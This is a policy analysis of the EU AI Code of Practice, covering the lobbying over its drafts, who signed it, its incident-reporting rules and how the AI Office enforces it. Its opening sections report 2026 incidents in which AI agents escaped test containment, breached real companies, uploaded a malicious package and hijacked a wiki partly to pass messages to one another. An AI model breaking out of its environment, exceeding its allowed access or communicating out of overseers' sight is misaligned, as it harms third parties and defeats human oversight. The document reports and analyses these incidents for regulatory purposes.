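In 2026, models from several companies broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The barrier between the test and the outside world had failed, and no user had jailbroken the models.

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

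Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

In the best-known case, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model.

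Measure 9.3 seems to fit these cases well. It counts cyber-attacks as cybersecurity breaches, so a signatory would have five days to report a serious one. The signatory would then have to explain in its root-cause analysis how the model got out of the test environment. But a company could raise two objections.

The AI Act's list of harms that make an incident serious doesn't include cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any conflicting interpretation. If a model broke into a company's server, took nothing and did no lasting damage, its developer could argue that there was no serious incident to report. Accepting that argument would leave the five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches with little effect of its own, so the AI Office has good reason to reject it. The argument would be even weaker if the model had exposed personal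 data, because that might breach EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The other objection is that the Act exempts "research, testing and development" on models that aren't on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that its application is unclear when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it had never released. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the exemption would not cover a model that was already on the market.

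Commitment 9 applies along the "entire model lifecycle", which, under the Code, includes development before release. A signatory has therefore promised to report an incident that happens before release, even if the Act doesn't require it to. However, the AI Office enforces the Act, not the Code, so it might be unable to penalise a signatory that broke this promise.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

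### What reached the AI Office

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed it of incidents before they became public. It isn't public whether Anthropic did so in a formal incident report. The accounts of the Commission's contacts with developers mention only OpenAI and Anthropic, so we can't tell from them whether Meta or Google reported anything. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it would only have had to report "without undue delay" under the Act, not within the five-day deadline.

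The EU AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Complete incident reports would have answered part of this, since they must identify the victims and describe the company's response. The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

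Two other incidents at OpenAI show why the definition of "serious" matters. In the first, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. In the second, outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim.

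A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no incident report on RubyGems. Press accounts conflict on whether it filed one on the hijacked German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says the Commission confirmed receiving a report but wouldn't say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Outsiders can't easily check, because incident reports don't have to be published. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" fairly narrowly.

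### No fixed deadline without harm

The wiki takeover caused no measurable harm. The Next Web points out that misbehaviour with no concrete consequence has no obvious reporting deadline. The same is true of a jailbreak that nobody is known to have used for harm.

At Larkspur, the forum post appeared on 1 February, but the first fixed deadline fell on 11 March, after someone had died. An early warning would have helped the AI Office, because a trick that defeats one company's filter may also work on another's. The only fallback is the rule that a signatory must update the Model Reports of its most capable models at least every six months, and that rule has exceptions.

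Deadlines that start when the company becomes aware of a failure also don't cover failures it hasn't noticed. Outside researchers discovered both the wiki takeover and the RubyGems activity. On 31 July, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour faster, but that is the company's own policy.

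There are good reasons not to set a reporting deadline for every jailbreak. Developers find new ones all the time, most of them unimportant, and the AI Office would have to read the reports and guard a growing collection of working attacks. Each Model Report already names foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would fail, so a narrower rule could give signatories five days to tell the Office when one of them occurs. Larkspur would then have had to report the forum post by 6 February. However, this rule would give signatories a reason to describe those conditions as narrowly as possible.

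## What developers, governments and campaigners wanted changed

Developers had asked for part of that reporting gap. The third draft asked signatories to track and report near misses as well as serious incidents. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, the unsigned industry paper that also opposed compulsory outside assessment, called for all reporting beyond confirmed serious incidents to be voluntary. The final text largely meets that request, since it doesn't require incident reports for near misses.

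Between the first draft in November 2024 and the final text in July 2025, developers, the US government and many European companies pressed the Commission for a less demanding Code or a delay. Campaigners, academics and members of the European Parliament wanted a stricter Code, and accused the Commission of giving the largest developers too much access to the drafting.

### Duties beyond the AI Act

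Developers complained mainly that the Code required things the AI Act doesn't. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli report in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" in February 2025 and said Meta wouldn't sign it in that form. Meta used the phrase "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobby paper on the second draft, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl. Google and Microsoft made much the same case to EU member states in confidential papers.

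Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, blamed the Code's missed deadline of 2 May on months of debate about ideas outside the AI Act's scope, including one that legislators had explicitly rejected (quoted in Haeck, 2025, *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*).

Two unsigned papers in the German parliament's lobby register are more specific. The earlier one, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected to fixed shares of engineering hours for testing, detailed instructions for protecting model weights, and reports every six months on whether a company was following its Framework. It also objected to giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request. The later paper proposed taking harmful manipulation off the compulsory risk list, because it depends heavily on the product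 built around a model and the Act already bans manipulative techniques in AI systems. It also proposed that the chairs delete the qualifications for testers, such as a PhD, and limit tests to the languages a developer claims to support.

The objection that a requirement isn't in the Act is weak by itself, because Article 55 doesn't specify how well a safeguard must work, and any code that explains the article has to add detail. The objection is stronger where the Act already sets a limit. Article 55 covers serious incidents and doesn't mention near misses, so the text supports the industry paper on that point.

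Both papers also wanted the Code to cover only models and leave AI systems to the Act's other rules. The earlier paper would have limited risk evaluation and mitigation to practices that developers can carry out "exclusively at the model layer". This would have been strange for safeguards, because Larkspur, the invented company with the dangerous biology model, would have had to assess its refusal training and ignore the filter and account checks that provide most of its protection. The final text's compromise, which takes the surrounding software into account, is more sensible for developers too.

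Both papers concentrated on the rules for who tests, how much a company has to write down and what it has to report. Neither asked the chairs to lower the standard for safeguards, but those rules still affect safeguards because the AI Office can judge a filter only from the tests and documents it receives.

### Uncertainty, cost and delay

In his 18 July statement that Meta would not sign the final text, Kaplan also complained of "legal uncertainties for model developers" (Kroet (2025)). He doesn't name the uncertain provisions in the passages the press quoted. Meta could have named some, such as the "sufficiently robust" standard.

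But developers had asked for much of that vagueness. The second-draft paper called for measures that were "more outcome-oriented and less prescriptive", and a company is less sure whether it has done enough when a rule states an outcome without a method. A fixed test for jailbreaks would have given Meta certainty but stopped it from choosing another test. Refusing to sign doesn't remove the uncertainty, because Meta then has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods satisfy Article 55.

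The papers' main argument about the burden of compliance was that paperwork would take engineers away from safety work. Their clearest example was an assessment due, under the third draft, four weeks after a company first notified the Commission of a model. The company would have had to forecast the model's capabilities, list its potential risks and plan how to mitigate them. The later paper argued that training would still be under way in most cases, so the document would be premature and misleading.

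The final chapter has no such assessment. Instead, a signatory must have confirmed its Framework, which covers all its models, by that point. This saves work, but the AI Office no longer gets early information about the safeguards planned for a particular model. The Ada Lovelace Institute had welcomed the third draft's mechanism for sharing information before release because it would improve the chance of finding risks in time.

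Twelve European digital-sector associations also thought the third draft required too much reporting. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that they called the draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction" in an open letter.

Google warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that "steps that slow approvals", requirements that expose trade secrets and departures from EU copyright law could hold back the development and release of models in Europe. It put the possible gain from AI at €1.4 trillion a year by 2034, or 8% of the European economy, but did not estimate how much of any loss the Code would cause.

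Signatories don't need to wait for the AI Office's approval, so any delay comes mostly from their own work, such as arranging outside tests. Europeans wait longer than others only if a company releases its model elsewhere before finishing those tests.

Microsoft was milder in public. Its president, Brad Smith, said in spring 2025 that the Code could be helpful, but that too many competing requirements would make it less so. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI asked mainly for compliance to be as simple as possible for European start-ups and smaller businesses, few of which would come under the safety chapter.

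Developers were more concerned about copyright than about safeguards. Someone from a non-profit that followed the drafting told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The employers' federation BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

### What Washington told the Commission

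In April 2025, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter about the third draft and copied several European governments. The letter wasn't public, so accounts of it come from reporters and lawyers, who differ on how much change the Mission sought.

The US government opposed adopting the Code in its then-current form, according to Bertuzzi and Whitford's report on its letter, *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (2025). A source told Volpicelli and colleagues that the US government called the Code excessively burdensome in the letter. Haeck quotes the letter: "Several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act." The US government asked for improvements "to better enable AI innovation", and the law firm DLA Piper describes suggestions to streamline the draft and delete provisions in *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act entry into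 application*.

Other accounts describe larger demands. According to MLex's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice*, Washington asked the Commission to pause the AI Act, or at least to fix the Code's flaws. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reports that Washington insisted on withdrawal of the Code. The wording Haeck quotes fits a request for changes better than a demand to scrap the Code, although Washington could have asked for a pause in the same letter and offered corrections as a fallback. None of the quoted passages mentions jailbreaks or the standard for safeguards.

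The letter repeated many of the companies' arguments. Kaplan had said in February that the US administration was prepared to defend American technology companies and that Meta would "make sure that they understand what we experience". His remarks show that Meta meant to brief the government, but not that it or any other company supplied the letter's text.

A leading AI scientist advised the drafters to treat the letter as helpful suggestions for improving the Code, MLex reported in *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful*. An EU official told Euronews (2025) in May that American companies were "very proactive" in the process and that the change of administration hadn't made them pull back.

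### The call for a two-year pause

On 3 July 2025, a week before the final Code appeared, the heads of 46 European companies and associations asked the Commission in a letter to pause the AI Act for two years. The version on the EU AI Champions Initiative's website now has nearly 60 signatories, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, Carrefour, Lufthansa and TotalEnergies.

They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations". The pause was to cover the rules for high-risk AI systems, due in August 2026, and the duties for general-purpose models, due within a month. They argued in the letter that the general-purpose duties were about to begin and the Code explaining them didn't exist yet. Dozens of start-ups, including Synthesia and Lovable, had published a similar appeal a few days earlier, according to a Sifted article that BeBeez republished.

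Most of these companies buy or build on AI models. An airline or a supermarket chain would not have to test a model's resistance to jailbreaking under the Code, and it might benefit if its supplier did. Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs were among the few signatories that make general-purpose models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, signed the letter even though he had said earlier in the year that Europe's key problem was its fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation.

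The Commission refused a general grace period "at this stage", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* reports that Virkkunen had been willing to consider a delay only if the Code wasn't ready in time. That condition could no longer be met once the experts had delivered the Code.

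Her condition also gave anyone who wanted the Act postponed a reason to want the Code late. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), campaigners made a similar point about the technical standards for high-risk systems, arguing that industry was mainly responsible for their delay and was now using it to ask for a pause. CCIA blamed the Code's delay on proposals beyond the Act's scope, while Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General-Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, attributed it partly to criticism from US technology companies and the Trump administration.

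The companies did get some leniency on timing. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that signatories may need time to implement the Code fully, and gives the cybersecurity measures as an example.

### Access to the drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based their report on leaked lobby papers and interviews with participants. They describe two levels of participation. Developers could attend dedicated workshops with the working group chairs. The reported invitation list included fifteen US companies, nearly half of the companies on it.

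Some 350 other organisations took part through working group meetings and plenaries. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, participants voted on them, and officials normally considered the top ten. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write comments in meetings. "The only option is reacting through emojis," said Dinah van der Geest of the rights group ARTICLE 19. Sources told the researchers that nobody circulated the minutes of the developers' workshops, despite a promise to do so. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to van der Geest, officials said only minor changes were still possible.

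Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed developers. CCIA later said that model providers made up only 5% of about 1,000 interest groups, although they were "the primary subjects of the code". But providers also had their own meetings with the people writing the code, so their small share of the plenary hardly put them at a disadvantage.

Meeting developers separately can be justified, since they know what their tests cost and which safeguards they can run. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the researchers that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. Withholding the minutes is harder to justify, because without them the other participants couldn't check or answer what developers had told the chairs.

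The report's other complaint was that the three consultants helping the AI Office run the process all had links to model providers. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, Accenture had bought Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies' paying members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. A slanted summary could have influenced the drafters, but the researchers gave no example of one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest but may be politically problematic. The two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

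Complaints about access grew as the text neared completion. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on 30 June that a few leading US companies had met bilaterally with the Commission and had exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz had recently retired as a principal adviser at the Commission. According to the Sifted article, officials presented a final draft to model providers on 2 July, eight days before the Code was published.

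Five members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, then asked the Commission how it had respected due process. In their letter, quoted in Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they objected that Parliament had had no say on significant late changes "while most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

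### Complaints that the drafts grew weaker

The Parliament's negotiators had earlier objected to the removal of discrimination from the compulsory risks. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they also argued that a code of practice could not narrow what the legislature had agreed, because under settled case law only the legislature may adopt a law's essential rules. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary. Like the developers, they complained that the Code departed from the Act, but they thought it demanded too little rather than too much.

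On 25 June, more than 40 academics and organisations, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code as Nobel Laureates Warn* quotes their claim that major developers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing". The signatories called for mandatory third-party testing and 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. In direct reply to the companies that wanted a pause, they also argued that a weak Code would shift the burden of compliance onto start-ups and smaller firms. If a model's developer doesn't make its safeguards robust, each business that builds on the model has to add its own or accept the risk.

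Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, signed too. In ALLAI's *AI Experts urge Von der Leyen to Resist Attacks on GPAI Code*, she compared complaints about regulation to a carmaker saying it can't build cars if they must have brakes.

Other critics thought the Code merely recorded what the largest companies already did. Küsters said this of the third draft, and objected that it had dropped regular reassessments and explicit protection for whistleblowers. The Ada Lovelace Institute described the safeguards as "considerably diluted from the first draft" and expected the Code to serve, for now, more as a compliance tool than as a way to raise standards. OpenAI's announcement partly supports this criticism. The company wrote that signing "reinforces" many of the safety measures it had pioneered, and listed its Preparedness Framework and its network of outside red-teamers.

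A code that copies common practice can still improve safety if some companies fall short of that practice. FAR.AI's 2026 tests suggest that some do, since some leading models resisted jailbreaks that others didn't. OpenAI can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, but because it signed the code, it also has to explain the change to the AI Office.

The charge that the code was weakened fits some parts of the text much better than others. The list of compulsory risks got shorter, the numerical targets were removed, and an explicit commitment to protect whistleblowers was dropped and never restored. The chairs later asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for whistleblowers because existing legal protection was limited. But the third draft made outside assessment harder to avoid, and the final text was the first version to require safeguards to withstand jailbreaking.

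### Who signed and who refused

Mistral was the first leading developer to commit to the code, and OpenAI followed on 11 July, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board's approval of the text. A week later, Smith said Microsoft would probably sign but needed to read the documents first (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation* reproduces the interview). Google announced on 30 July that it would sign, despite its reservations.

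xAI followed a day later with half a signature. It accepted the Safety and Security chapter and rejected the other two as "profoundly detrimental to innovation", with copyright provisions that were "clearly over-reach" (Stieffatre, in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*). In the fuller statement that The Decoder published in *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI said that part of the Act and the Code "promotes AI safety". So a company that thought most of the Code harmful still agreed to make its safeguards robust under attack.

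Meta is the only large developer known to have refused to sign any of the Code. Kaplan objected to legal uncertainty and overreach, and argued that the Code could slow AI progress in Europe and hurt European companies, as The Decoder reported in *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. He didn't single out the safety chapter, which Meta could have signed alone, as xAI did.

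When the Commission published its first list on 1 August, Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies. In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, IBM and Black Forest Labs were on the list. Accexible, which was listed in April 2026, no longer was, and the Commission gave no reason on the page. DeepSeek wasn't listed either, but a company's absence doesn't prove that it considered the Code and refused to sign.

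The number of signatories is a poor measure of support for the safety chapter, because most of them probably have no model with systemic risk. These companies can still sign the chapter voluntarily if they tell the Commission which models it will cover. The signatures of the half-dozen or so frontier companies are the ones that matter for jailbreak resistance, and nearly all the American and European companies in that group have signed.

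### How much influence the record shows

Both sides agree that the text changed in the developers' favour. Google wrote that the final version "comes closer" to supporting Europe's economic goals than it did at the start. Benifei, who had pushed for a stricter text, said that "model providers obtained important concessions". Neither statement shows why the chairs made any particular change.

The best-documented case is discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory saw papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and the third draft made this change. The shared wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, or at least drew on a common source. But they had sent the papers to member states, and Corporate Europe Observatory doesn't trace the request from there to the chairs. The chairs gave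 a legal reason for the change, and they defended their narrow reading of systemic risk even after publication, when negotiations were over. The companies may have persuaded the chairs, or the two may simply have agreed.

Other claims rest mainly on timing. The US letter arrived more than six weeks after the third draft, so it could have influenced only the final text, which dropped that draft's RAND SL3 security goal. However, no published account shows that the US government asked for that change, and the final text also made the search for other risks stricter.

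Nemitz and Oueslati describe a more general form of pressure, in which a company could seek concessions by threatening not to sign, because the Commission wanted famous names on a voluntary Code. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke". Meta used this pressure openly in February. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission could resist, since it could give the Code general validity without any signatures. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act has since removed that power, which leaves companies in a stronger position when the Code is next revised.

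Still, the developers lost several arguments they cared about. Harmful manipulation stayed on the list of systemic risks, outside evaluation remained compulsory with exceptions, and the security appendix became more detailed than the third draft's. After publication, CCIA conceded that the safety measures were more streamlined but called the Code overly prescriptive.

The chairs have said little about who persuaded them. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they mention feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but they don't link any of these to a specific provision. Publishing the minutes of the developers' workshops would do more to show who persuaded the chairs than any further study of the drafts.

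The table sets the main demands beside the outcome.

| Demand | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the duties for general-purpose models | European companies; reportedly the US government | The Commission refused; the duties began on 2 August 2025 |
| Shorten and simplify the Code | US government, trade associations, industry papers | The chairs cut the safety commitments from 16 to ten |
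| Drop fixed shares of engineering hours | Industry paper on the second draft | The chairs removed all numerical targets |
| Make security rules less prescriptive | Industry paper on the second draft | Detailed measures remain, but signatories may use equivalents |
| Make outside assessment voluntary | Industry paper on the third draft | It stays compulsory, with exceptions, but covers only model evaluation |
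| Remove harmful manipulation from the compulsory risks | Industry paper on the third draft | It stays, with a narrower definition |
| Make discrimination an optional risk | Google, Microsoft | Signatories must consider it but may find that it isn't systemic |
| Make risks to fundamental rights compulsory | The Act's negotiators, civil society groups | They remain outside the four specified risks, but the open search is stricter |
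| Limit reporting to confirmed serious incidents | Industry paper on the third draft | Near misses need no incident report of their own |
| Drop the early assessment of each model | Industry paper on the third draft | The final text has no such assessment |
| Limit tests to supported languages | Industry paper on the third draft | The rules on testing don't mention languages |
| Restore explicit whistleblower protection | Küsters, Ada Lovelace Institute | Non-retaliation appears only as a sign of a healthy risk culture |

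## How the Code has been applied and enforced

The Commission refused the two-year pause that European companies wanted, but the AI Act had already given developers a year in which nobody could penalise them. Their duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. By early December 2026, the Commission had used its new powers only to ask questions, and had announced no fine and no decision on any company's safeguards.

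### Which models have to comply, and since when

A model first put on the market after 2 August 2025 must comply from its release. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company could therefore still be selling a model from spring 2025 whose filter can be bypassed within minutes, and the Commission could do little about it under Article 55 before the 2027 deadline.

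A new release doesn't always count as a new model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes Commission guidelines that count later development from the same large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that released a model in early 2025, trained it further and sold the result in 2026 could therefore argue that it still had until 2027 to comply. The most capable models of late 2026 probably come from newer training runs, so this gap mainly affects older and cheaper models.

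The year without enforcement also complicates the best-known case, in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, a few weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't fine it for anything it did before August. The Commission could reply that the duties already applied, and that OpenAI continued to violate them if it left a faulty risk assessment uncorrected into August.

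### The powers, from questions to recall

The AI Office exercises the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure.

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. It might ask Larkspur, the invented company with the dangerous biology model, for the results of its filter tests and a list of the attacks its testers tried. If Larkspur doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, Larkspur also risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

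The Commission can demand access to the model if the answers aren't enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk itself. This access can go much further than what outside evaluators are due under the Code. It can include the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for all the access the company's employees have, and more.

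Two details matter particularly for testing safeguards:

- The Commission can make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do.
- It can set minimum requirements for the model's speed and capacity. Ruling out even a rare jailbreak takes thousands of attempts, which a slow connection could make impractical.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider whether they had a contract with the developer, or another one, during at least the previous 12 months. It only has to take these ties into account, though, and may have to accept some of them. The Code has no similar rule for evaluators who work for both a developer and the regulator.

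Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The company can instead offer commitments, such as adding a second filter and verifying its customers. The Commission can make those commitments binding and reopen the case if the company breaks them.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher. The limit would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €200 million, since 3% of that is only €6 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the breach to decide, or from the end of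 the breach if it is a continuing one.

Finally, the Commission can have a company restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier mentioned this power on 11 September 2026, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as saying that "it is high time for these providers to get their house in order." He reserved these measures for "extreme cases".

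The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm to health or safety, it can order interim measures based on a provisional finding, even before it opens proceedings. For instance, it could stop a company from offering a model. Interim measures would be the obvious response if a universal jailbreak for biological questions spread and Larkspur refused to address it.

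### Dialogue before force

The AI Office says it would rather not use most of these powers. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, calls "technical compliance dialogues" the Office's "first tool of choice". In these dialogues, the Office assesses whether a company complies and discusses how the company could improve its practices. The dialogues began during the first year, and the Office expected to intensify them after August 2026. The Office may use its formal powers where the dialogues "are not sufficient".

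If the Office learns that a filter fails when users write in Finnish, a phone call to the developer will probably get it fixed sooner than a formal procedure that allows 21 days for a reply. Engineers may also speak more openly when they don't expect their answers to go into a case file.

However, nobody outside the talks can tell what they achieve, because the Office hasn't had to publish which weaknesses it found, which ones a company repaired or how long the repairs took. A developer might also prolong the talks for months while it continues to sell a model with weak safeguards, and the Commission has set no public deadline for using its enforcement powers.

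Virkkunen told Euractiv in August that the Commission hadn't sent its first formal requests to every provider because it had already been in very close contact with some of them. She didn't say which companies had received requests and which hadn't.

Signing the Code makes such a dialogue easier. A signatory has already sent the AI Office a Framework and Model Reports, which the two sides can discuss. With a non-signatory such as Meta, the Office first has to find out how the company manages risk, and will presumably need to ask more questions. The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Non-signatories therefore can't avoid the Code's content entirely. Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider commitments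 made under a code of practice when it sets a fine.

Signing the Code has not spared OpenAI and Anthropic from scrutiny, as the Commission has asked its most pointed questions about these two companies.

### Who does the work

The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Earlier in the year, Pisonero Hernández counted 40 people working on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Both figures are well below the 100 that Hinton, Russell and others demanded for the safety unit in June 2025.

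Thirty-six people could examine one company's safeguards thoroughly, but would struggle to do so for every frontier developer several times a year while also reading incoming Model Reports and incident reports. The consortia led by FAR.AI and Capgemini should help with the testing. The Office also has a new Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, who specialises in the safety and verification of AI systems.

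A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel can issue an alert by simple majority. The alert allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model and ask for measures. If a panel member learned of a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models, the panel could alert the Commission without waiting for any company to report it.

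The Office has also opened channels for reporting breaches, which are listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Staff of AI companies can report possible violations through a secure whistleblower tool, as the chairs had wanted. Businesses that build on a model can complain about its developer through a separate channel. These businesses may well notice a weak safeguard early, because their customers will complain to them first.

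### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of July 2026, did not change the duties in Article 55 or the date for enforcing them. It mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, to 2 December 2027 for most and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. The companies that had asked for a pause got one for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models.

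The Commission can no longer make the standard for safeguards binding on Meta by giving the Code general validity, because the Omnibus ended that option.

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. The ban covers harm that a signatory could rule out as a systemic risk under the Code, and it applies whether or not advanced capabilities caused that harm. The AI Office enforces the ban where the same company provides both the system and the underlying model, so a developer that runs a chatbot on its own model would answer to the Office. The ban applies to systems, however, and doesn't add to the Code's standard for models.

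When the European Commission announced the start of enforcement, it listed the Code's four risks and "threats to fundamental rights" as the systemic risks that developers have to address. This list is closer to what the Act's negotiators had wanted than to the chairs' narrower reading. A press release can't change the Code, but a signatory that dismisses threats to fundamental rights too quickly should expect the Office to ask why.

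### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it got its enforcement powers. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, found misleading. He describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

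Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission's safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI, and how much access they give to outside evaluators. The Commission also asked what companies do with security recommendations from outside and how they monitor the use of a model after release. It wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright.

In October, she told the Scientific Panel that the questions on security included whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). By then, the Commission was also pursuing the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called these cases the first test of the rules.

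The Scientific Panel helped write the questions for the two companies. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the questions covered "all instances" in which models had breached containment. This includes harmless escapes, which the Code doesn't require companies to report.

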